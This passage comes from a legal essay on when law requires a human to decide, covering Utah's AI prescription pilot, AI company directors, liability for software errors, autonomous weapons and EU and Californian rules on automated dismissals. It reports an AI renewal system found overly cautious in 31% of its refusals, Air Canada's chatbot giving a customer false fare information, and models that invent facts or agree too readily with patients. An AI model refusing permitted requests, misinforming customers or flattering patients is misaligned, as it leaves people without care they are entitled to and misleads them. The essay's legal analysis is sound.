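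The legal fiction meets the requirement for a mental process even though no one has done any thinking. The Australian Parliament evaded that requirement if the law needed a human mind for its own sake, but preserved its purpose if the law mainly needed an official who could be held to account.

### The employer's right to direct

A company's right to instruct its staff also comes from law. Under section 106 of Germany's Trade Code, an employer may specify the content, place and time of work "at reasonable discretion", within the limits of the contract, collective agreements and statutes. Reasonable discretion means weighing the employer's interests against the worker's. The section requires the employer to consider any disability the worker has.

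A direction that fails this test does not bind the worker. In one case, an employer told a man who worked in Dortmund to work in Berlin for six months, after colleagues refused to keep working with him. He did not go, and the employer dismissed him. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that employees need not follow an unreasonable direction, even while they wait for a court to rule on it.

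Lawyers disagree about whether software can exercise this discretion. Sceptics argue, in line with the reasoning behind section 35a, that weighing interests requires attention to the particular worker and week, while a scheduling program uses only what its designers or managers thought to record. The data may include a nurse's usual childcare, but it won't include her mother's fall last night. On this view, the employer exercises its discretion only when it sets up the program, not when each shift is assigned.

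The other side can point to the Federal Labour Court's holding that an employer's direction is judged by whether the result is fair, whatever reasoning led to it. On that test, a fair rota would be binding even if no human had thought about it.

A direction expresses the employer's will, which raises a separate doubt about whether it can come from a program at all. A 2012 contract ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggests that it can. A customer booking a flight had entered "still unknown" as the second passenger's name, and the airline's system had confirmed the booking. The court treated the confirmation as the airline's own statement and interpreted it as a human reader would. By the same reasoning, an employer that lets software send out the rota can hardly deny that the rota is its own.

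I find the second view more convincing for ordinary shifts, but it gives the employer a reason to keep someone available.

 

Suppose the nurse reports her mother's fall and the program can't take it into account. The shift may then be unreasonable, and she may be free to stay at home. A language model that could read her message and rearrange the week would meet the standard more often than the program, and perhaps more often than a busy manager. Section 106 therefore restricts what an employer may order much more than who or what may work out the order. (Separate rules on automated decisions may still entitle her to a human one.)

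### Prescriptions in Utah

Licensing laws reserve many approvals for people. An engineer certifies a bridge, and a doctor certifies a death. In the United States, state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. In January 2026, Utah made an exception for Doctronic, a company whose AI chatbot renews prescriptions for $4.

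The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) permits Doctronic to authorise a renewal "using its artificial intelligence technology". The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement gives this power to the company and doesn't license the AI, which fits a 2024 Utah law that forbids public bodies to recognise AI as a legal person.

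Utah's licensing division promises not to take action against Doctronic for these renewals for 12 months, with one possible extension. The promise also covers clinicians whose only part in a renewal is "being the named prescriber" and who have no direct contact with the patient. In effect, the written agreement allows nominal approval, since a doctor's name may appear on a renewal that the doctor never considered. Patients keep their right to sue, and either side can end the arrangement at any time.

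Doctronic's AI in Utah may renew about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed them. It may not handle controlled substances or change a treatment. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians were to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before they went to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they had been sent. But seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that it was still in its first phase, with doctors checking every renewal. The state had removed the legal barrier, but doctors remained involved because of caution about the AI's reliability.

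Fierce Healthcare gives these results for the first five months:

| What the AI recommended | Share of cases | What Doctronic's physicians thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing | 72% | The first reviewer agreed in 91% of cases, and the first or second in 97% |
| Not renewing | 28% | They agreed in 69% of cases and found the AI overly cautious in 31% |

The review method behind the 97 per cent figure favoured the AI. A second physician reviewed a case when the first wanted more information, but apparently not when the first approved, so the second review could only raise the score. The reviewers also worked for the company. More encouragingly, many of the AI's errors were on the cautious side, which usually leads to a delay and a conversation with a doctor.

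Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. In 13 renewals, two reviewing physicians both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many renewals they reviewed, and comparing it with doctors' error rate would require putting doctors' renewals through the same review. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits.

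The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had begun, and in April it asked the state to suspend it. The board argued that the task belongs to licensed practitioners because every refill calls for a fresh look at doses, side effects and interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill. It added that state law had not required it to consult the board, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

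Doctronic, in its proposal to the state, says instead that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient, or by following a standard list of questions. Both descriptions come from interested parties, and both are probably true of some doctors. Where Doctronic is right, the law has been reserving a signature for doctors rather than a judgement, and the AI may ask more questions than the doctor did.

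The better objection is that the AI may lack the records it needs. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests for safe use. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. A doctor without those records would have the same problem, so this is an argument for giving the system the records or taking those medicines off the list.

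Other proposals would change the law. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would count an AI system as a "practitioner licensed by law" if the Food and Drug Administration had cleared the system and a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug. The bill was still in committee in April 2026. An amendment submitted in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would treat AI prescriptions at military hospitals as if a licensed provider had written them. ABC News reports bills in Iowa and Idaho that would license AI medical services.

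Utah has added pilots in acne care and postpartum physical therapy, with outside evaluators, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). In the acne pilot, the AI can issue a first prescription, but KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must review every case.

### The case for AI directors

Company law has had no such pilot. In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Daeenabi (2025) argues that American states should let corporations appoint AI directors alongside human directors and directors that are themselves companies. Daeenabi claims that AI directors could do things human directors can't, that the usual justifications for requiring directors to be natural persons fail, that a choice would suit American ideals better than a ban, and that the legal change would be simple.

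The practical argument for AI directors starts with the fact that outside directors see little of the company. They typically meet a handful of times a year and depend on papers that management has prepared. An AI director could read every contract, complaint and safety report, and compare them with what the chief executive told the board. It would not be a friend of the chief executive or hope for another term. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, which strengthens this argument.

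Freedom of contract may be the stronger argument for allowing AI directors. Delaware lets a company's founding document set directors' qualifications, give some directors more votes than others, and even hand the board's powers to other people. Stockholders can usually remove a director without giving a reason. Since nobody would have to buy shares in a company with an AI director, investors could reasonably ask why they may not give a machine a vote on the board too.

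Human directors seldom pay damages from their own pockets, because insurance and exemptions in company charters protect them, and a company could hold money in reserve against its AI director's mistakes. The argument that an AI has nothing to lose is therefore not enough to justify reserving directorships for people.

One reply is that a board can already get most of these benefits from an AI adviser without a vote, which can read the same contracts and warn the same directors. Supporters can answer that a chief executive may ignore an adviser but has to count a vote. That is true, but the vote will matter only when the human directors are split or the AI has enough votes to outnumber them.

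It is also unclear who would control an AI director's vote, since whoever writes its instructions, chooses its information or decides when to update it could influence that vote. If that person is the chief executive, the independent director is a second vote for management. Stockholders who elect a human can expect roughly the same director next spring. Luna's model changed within months, and if it held a board seat, it would be unclear whether the new version was still the director the stockholders had elected. A statute could require stockholders to approve each replacement and bar management from writing the instructions.

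If many companies chose the same model as a director, hundreds of boards would share its blind spots. American antitrust law generally forbids one person to be a director of two large competitors, because that person could coordinate them. Two copies of one model might reach the same pricing strategy without communicating, and it is hard to say whether they would count as one director or two.

Finally, directors choose what the company is for, within the limits that stockholders and the law set. They decide whether to sell it, or to close a plant that loses money but supports a town. Moor's one prohibition was on letting computers choose our basic goals, and the board makes many of those choices for a company. This is an argument against a board with an AI majority, but a weak one against a single AI on a board of nine, because the other eight directors can outvote it.

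A single optional board seat for an AI therefore seems defensible, provided that somebody outside management controls the AI and answers for it. Britain already allows something close, since a company with one human director could give another seat to a firm that votes as its AI recommends. Unlike the AI, the firm can hold money, sign contracts and be sued.

### Reasons and dates

Delaware's "natural person" rule can still serve a purpose, though its drafters were not thinking of language models. A useful test is to imagine adding "or an AI system" after "person" and ask what would go wrong if the system were flawless.

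The reasons for licensing prescribers may have very little to do with their being human. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) traces medical licensing to the late nineteenth century, when patients faced a market of unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. In 1910 the Flexner Report exposed how much medical schools varied, and common standards followed. The purpose was to test competence before anyone got hurt, and an AI could in principle pass a suitable test. Bressman criticises Utah's pilot for letting a company set its own benchmarks, and proposes a licence for AI with national standards. Board-style exams would not be enough, because models can do well on them and still make things up or agree too readily with patients.

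Section 35a can't be explained by its date in the same way, since legislators wrote it about computers. But the computers of 2017 mostly followed fixed rules, and people could fairly assume that none of them would notice an unusual case. That is much harder to assume now. Better software doesn't remove the other reason for the rule, which is that discretion often involves choosing between values, and citizens can hold an elected government to account for the officials who make those choices. A minister who published the system's priorities and answered for its decisions would partly address this concern.

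The British rule requires at least one human director so that there is somebody to question and, if necessary, ban from running companies. Before it took effect in 2008, a company could have no human directors at all, and an investigator might find one company behind another. This reason for the rule would still apply however much AI improved. One person is enough for that purpose, so Delaware's requirement that every director be human needs some further justification. The worries about control and common models provide part of it.

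The Ohio and Missouri bills are recent and mention AI by name, so their bans are deliberate. They also declare AI non-sentient, but that alone is no reason to keep it from making decisions, since people already let thermostats decide when to turn on the heating. If the worry is that a company might blame its AI manager, requiring a named human to answer for the manager's decisions would address that more directly than restricting who may hold the title.

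## Who is liable when an order or approval goes wrong

A company whose software makes a bad decision may have to pay compensation, and sometimes one of its officers faces a fine or prison. Courts have mostly been able to decide who is liable for a machine's mistake using rules much older than AI. It is less clear whether these rules give anyone a reason to make the decisions themselves.

### How liability reaches an employer

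An employer is generally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If a forklift driver runs into a visitor, the visitor can sue the warehouse company as well as the driver. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work, can insure against accidents, and is well placed to reduce them.

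Software doesn't fit the rule neatly, because a program is not an employee and can't commit a legal wrong. One solution is to treat the program's actions as the company's own, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice did with the airline's booking confirmation.

Another is the non-delegable duty. A company or public body may pay someone else to carry out such a duty, but it remains liable for how the duty is performed. In 2000 a ten-year-old English girl, Annie Woodland, suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held in 2013 that the education authority would be liable if the contractor's staff had been careless, even though it did not employ them and had not been careless itself. By analogy, a hospital that owes its patients safe staffing would still owe them that duty if it bought software to schedule its staff.

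But liability in the Woodland case still depended on somebody having been careless. A hospital might choose a well-tested scheduler, set it up properly, and find one night that it has left a ward short of staff. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose judging such systems by objective standards of behaviour. Under that approach, a rota that no competent manager would have issued could make the hospital liable even if every person involved had been careful.

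The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and makes the producer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. That includes defects that arise because the system kept learning after delivery, the situation in which Matthias thought it unfair to blame anyone. Member states have until this month to put the directive into national law. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would help a patient who fell on an understaffed ward, but not a worker the software wrongly dismissed.

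### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the airline issuing his ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out refunds after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied, and the airline refused his request.

He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal said this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission", as the law firm Lerners recounts. It decided for Moffatt in February 2024, finding that the airline owed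 him a duty of care and had carelessly given him false information, and that he lost money by relying on it. Business Law Today puts the award at about C$650, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada's chatbot had no power to grant a refund, and the tribunal didn't treat its answer as an approval. It held the airline liable for its own failure to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, so it didn't have to decide the chatbot's legal status. A company can therefore have to pay for a promise it never authorised its software to make. The decision doesn't bind any court, but few courts seem likely to accept the airline's argument.

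Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause, so the section doesn't make them automatically liable. Since October, Connecticut has had a similar rule for employers accused of discrimination, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The state's human rights commission may take an employer's anti-bias testing into account, but testing doesn't guarantee protection.

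### Whether the supplier is liable as well

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. He was not hired for any of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination but did not sue any of the employers.

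American discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that a supplier can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*). The agent in this theory is the company Workday, not its program. Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating to an automated agent from delegating to a human one.

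She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a supplier secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool don't know this, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the supplier can't be liable as their agent, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. By contrast, a company that sells spreadsheet software is not an employer's agent merely because the employer uses the software to filter out everyone over forty, since the employer made that decision itself.

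Many tools fall between these cases, because they rank applicants and leave a recruiter to choose. Chang, in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that a recommendation which recruiters almost never override counts for as much as an automatic rejection, so its supplier should count as an agent too. An agent normally works under the control of whoever appointed it, but employers can't inspect Workday's model. Chang replies that they keep enough control because they can switch features off, audit the results and overrule them. If courts agree, a recruiter's nominal approval won't protect the supplier, which would be liable because it has real authority over who gets an interview. The employer would also be liable, because it has formal authority over that decision.

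The case has not reached trial. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged forty and over to join a collective claim. In June 2026 she let most of the newer claims proceed, including claims under California law by people who neither live in California nor applied for jobs there (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look only at qualifications. HR Dive reports that Workday has also argued that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue over unintended effects, as two federal appeals courts have held.

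On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company as calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This similarity is weak evidence, because most applications end in rejection or silence whoever reads them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Until there is a ruling on the evidence, *Mobley* establishes that a supplier can be liable as an agent, but not that Workday was an agent or that it discriminated.

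The 2024 order also cites an earlier ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable under the federal statutes on race and age discrimination. A hiring manager who rejects someone for being too old exposes the company, but not himself, to damages. These statutes therefore give companies a reason to control how they hire, but little reason to have a human make each decision.

### Personal certification

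Other laws make particular people liable. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief finance officer of a public company to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that as far as they know it contains no important falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the Act's requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if the false certification is wilful.

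To convict an officer, prosecutors have to prove what the officer knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had admitted taking part in fraud there, but Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Recovering bonuses is easier. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, its chief executive and finance chief may have to return a year's bonuses and profits from selling its shares. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that this applies even when the misconduct was someone else's.

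Because of this risk, officers who must certify the accounts commonly ask division heads to certify their parts, and the division heads ask their own staff. If software approved the invoices, the finance chief would want somebody to certify that it had worked properly. But the Act doesn't require chief executives to check millions of entries themselves. A finance chief could let an AI approve every invoice and still certify honestly if the company had tested the controls around it and reported any serious weakness.

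Britain introduced a similar regime for senior bank managers in 2016, after very few of them had suffered any penalty for the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and a written statement lists what that manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must prove that the manager failed to take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. A manager who makes a decision that causes a bank to fail can also be imprisoned for up to seven years, if the manager knew of the risk and behaved far worse than could reasonably be expected.

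One of the few fines shows how the regime might apply to AI. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB properly checked whether its main supplier was ready. He had accepted assurances too easily, and he was fined even though he didn't run the supplier's computers or cause their faults. A manager who did the same with an AI supplier could expect similar treatment.

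It is still unclear how much checking is enough. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year what assurance it expects from senior managers when AI harms customers.

### What directors may rely on

Directors approve a company's largest decisions, usually on information from other people. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. The directors had heard a twenty-minute presentation and had not read the agreement. The decision alarmed boards, and the next year Delaware let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, but not for acting in bad faith.

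Bad faith is also the test for the duty of oversight, which grew out of the *Caremark* case of 1996. Directors breach this duty if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they knowingly ignore the problems reported through it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), stockholders sued the board of an ice cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. The court let the claim proceed because the board apparently had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's held that officers owe a similar duty within their own departments.

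AI that screens complaints or looks for fraud can determine which warnings reach the board. The legal scholar Pierluigi Matera, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that directors can't consciously ignore a warning that the system never produced, so a missed risk alone doesn't make them liable. But they have to respond to signs that the system itself is failing. If its alerts fall sharply while whistleblowers and regulators keep finding problems, a board that does nothing may be acting in bad faith.

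In *AI In The C-Suite*, Mojica imagines a board whose AI flags only 40 per cent of possible illegal kickbacks. The directors might well escape liability for the failures, because they had a system and no sign that it was missing the rest. Their position would be much worse if a test had shown them the 40 per cent figure. Liability that depends on knowledge can therefore discourage people from testing their software, unless failing to test is itself a breach.

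Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, or on "any other person" who they reasonably believe is an expert and whom the company chose with reasonable care. Mojica argues that AI is not a person in this sense, and notes that every case so far has involved information from humans. California's rule is similar, but a post on the legal site JD Supra points out that the state defines "person" loosely enough that whether AI counts is open to argument.

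Mojica's reading seems right for Delaware, but boards can largely work around it. Directors are relying on an officer if the finance chief studies an AI's valuation and presents it in a report, and on a consulting firm if the firm runs the model. The rule therefore gives directors a reason to want a human or a company between themselves and the AI, though that intermediary may either scrutinise the AI's work or just sign off on it. Directors who rely on the AI directly lose one defence, but that alone doesn't make them liable. A court would still ask whether they had been grossly careless or acted in bad faith.

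### Orders to use force

Liability is hardest to apply when the order is to kill. Money can't undo the harm, the victims often have no court to turn to, and the person who gave the order may be far away. International criminal law has long dealt with distant commanders. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also have resulted from their failure to control those forces properly.

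Commanders can be liable for their troops' crimes without ordering them or even being in the same country, but distance can help their defence. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, over murder, rape and pillage by troops he had sent to the Central African Republic. The appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had not properly considered how little a remote commander might be able to do.

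Command responsibility is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. If a drone bombs a wedding because its software mistook the guests for soldiers, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a similar gap in the rules that make one party liable for another's wrong, because the people behind an AI that acts by itself can lack the required state of mind. It proposes treating the harm as the result of a risk that the developer created and failed to reduce.

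A prosecutor could still charge a commander who sent out the drone knowing it would hit civilians. Carelessness is much harder to punish, because the court generally requires intent and knowledge. The state that used the drone may owe reparations, but states can't go to prison. So Sparrow's worry that nobody could fairly be punished has some basis in law, at least for attacks nobody intended.

American policy tries to have people judge autonomous weapons before they are used. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them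 before development and again before use. Some systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt from this approval.

American officials say that what counts as "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that the judgement may be about where, when and why to use the weapon, rather than about each shot. The directive also requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. A commander could therefore comply by approving an area, a period and a type of target, and leaving the individual attacks to the machine.

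Having a person approve every target doesn't guarantee more human judgement. In *'Lavender'*, published by +972 Magazine, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system marked for bombing in Gaza, mostly checking that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined targets independently. If the officers' account is right, a human approved each strike but the software largely determined who was targeted. A commander who spent a day deciding whether and where to use an autonomous weapon might exercise more judgement than an officer who approved each target in 20 seconds.

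The 2023 directive is policy, so the department can change it without new legislation. That mattered in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and moved to cut the company off. OpenAI then reached an agreement that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. The strength of that limit depends on what the policy requires, and the directive relies heavily on the word "appropriate", which is open to interpretation.

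In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. In December 2024, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

The better reason for keeping nuclear launch decisions with people is that one mistake could be irreversible. Liability can't be the main reason, since after a nuclear war there might be no court left to try anyone. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A modern system might make that error far less often than a tired officer, but nobody can measure how it would perform in real nuclear crises, because there have been so few. Each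 government also has to trust the other's system.

### What liability implies about control

Like accountability, liability can fall on someone who never saw the decision, such as a chief executive who loses a bonus over someone else's fraud. Liability therefore explains why there must be a person or company to pay or face punishment, but not why the liable party must make each decision.

The best reply is that liability is also meant to prevent harm. People who will have to pay for mistakes take more care, for example by checking decisions before they take effect. But how much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose the warehouse's software approves 10,000 orders a month, the firm bears the whole cost of every mistake, and a human reviewer would catch 80 per cent of the mistakes.

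| | Small orders | Large orders | Large orders with better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders a month | 9,500 | 500 | 500 |
| Average mistakes a month | 19 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of each mistake | £200 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Loss that review would prevent | £3,040 | £32,000 | £3,200 |
| Cost of reviewing every order | £19,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |

The firm should have people review large orders but not small ones. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) likewise suggests reviewing only critical decisions, because AI agents make too many decisions too quickly for people to oversee them all. Once the software makes a tenth as many large mistakes, reviewing large orders costs more than it saves, and a fully liable firm has good reason to stop. Deterrence therefore becomes a weaker argument for human approval as AI improves.

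A company has less reason to check decisions when other people bear the loss, as workers may when software wrongly dismisses them. Making the company liable would give it a financial reason to review dismissals, though it might buy better software instead of hiring a reviewer.

Personal penalties have a stronger effect, because nobody can insure against prison. An officer who risks prison may insist on approving things even when the approval costs the company more than it saves. That probably explains many of the signatures in large organisations, but it doesn't show that they improve decisions. If officers are guilty only when they knew about a problem, the same fear can make them avoid finding out. The British rule avoids this better, because ignorance doesn't excuse a manager who fails to take reasonable steps. Those steps may include testing a system, limiting it and being ready to stop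 it, as well as approving some of its decisions.

Deterrence also fails when the liable person could not have prevented the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine that when a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage, the law can punish only Walmart, never the employee. Walmart can screen and supervise its staff, but it can't watch everyone all the time. They expect the same difficulty with AI agents, because owners often won't know what their agents are trying to do, and monitoring every step would remove the benefit of using them.

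One proposed solution is a new kind of company, owned by identifiable people but run by AI systems, which would hold the money and computing power those systems need. If the company caused harm, it would pay damages and have less left to pursue its goals, so the systems running it would have a reason to be careful. The owners would still be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. This would work only if AI systems had stable goals and planned around the loss of resources, which they may not do. If they did, a penalty could deter the system that made the decision, and people would have less reason to keep approving its decisions themselves out of fear of liability.

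## What the law counts as a human decision

Some laws require a person to make or review certain decisions. Lawmakers must then decide how much that person has to do for the decision to count as human, since a manager who clicks "approve" under a dismissal letter may have done very little. Lawmakers and courts in Europe, California and Colorado have drawn the line in different places, so the same dismissal can be a human decision under one rule and an automated one under another.

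### Decisions based solely on software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a dismissal does. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

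The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having somebody press a button. By 1992, while working on an earlier version of the rule, the European Commission had warned of a related danger, that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a computer's output because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character". To close the loophole, European data protection regulators said in guidance revised in 2018 that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". Under the guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

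In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this approach to dismissals. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud, and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that the human role in the decisions had been little more than symbolic.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case and held that a score can itself be the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA would not reveal how it had weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank decided. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract.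 Otherwise the bank could say that a person had decided, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and nobody would have to answer for the scoring under Article 22.

The court did not define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. That is good evidence that the score influenced decisions, but weaker evidence that loan officers were careless, because a conscientious officer would also nearly always agree with a very accurate score. The ruling should concern employers that buy scores from an outside supplier, because a supplier's score could be an automated decision even if a manager signs every letter.

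Article 22 still has its original wording, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier to rely on the contract exception, though people could still ask for human intervention afterwards. Britain, which kept the regulation when it left the EU, has already replaced its own version of the article. Since February 2026 a decision there counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and most such decisions are lawful if the person affected can contest them and obtain human intervention.

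### Oversight and the duty to decide

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the people responsible for them more than individual decisions. It classifies software as "high-risk" if it helps to hire, promote, dismiss or evaluate workers, or assigns tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. The maker must design such software so that a person can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The maker must also enable that person to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

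These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and several other uses. They don't require a human to make each decision. Under the AI Act, an employer could let software issue written warnings while a trained supervisor watched the results and occasionally stepped in. Article 22 would still apply to each warning that was serious enough.

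The EU's platform work directive is much blunter. It covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, even if they are self-employed. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their account or contract "shall be taken by a human being". The platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. The people who oversee the platform's software must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

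Unlike Article 22, the directive has no exception for consent, so a courier can't waive the protection. But it doesn't define what taking a decision means, so a platform could employ one person to click through hundreds of suspensions and argue that a human took each one. National courts will probably have to decide whether that counts, and the Amsterdam judgment suggests how they might rule.

### Corroboration in California

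California's governor vetoed a bill on automated management in 2025 but signed a narrower one, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) called it the first such law in the nation. From 1 July 2027, California employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee.

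A stricter rule applies when the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a word the bill leaves undefined. A human reviewer must then corroborate the system's output. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the supporting material can include managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

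It is less clear how independent the reviewer has to be. Earlier versions of the bill required "an independent investigation". A late amendment replaced that phrase and allowed the reviewer to corroborate the decision with "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output". That check would catch a program that added up the absences wrongly, but not an absence recorded against the wrong employee, because the program and the reviewer would both be using the same faulty record.

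The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software, that a human reviewed and corroborated the result, and whom to contact. Employees can also ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. If a case reaches court and it is clear that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though a court can order other relief.

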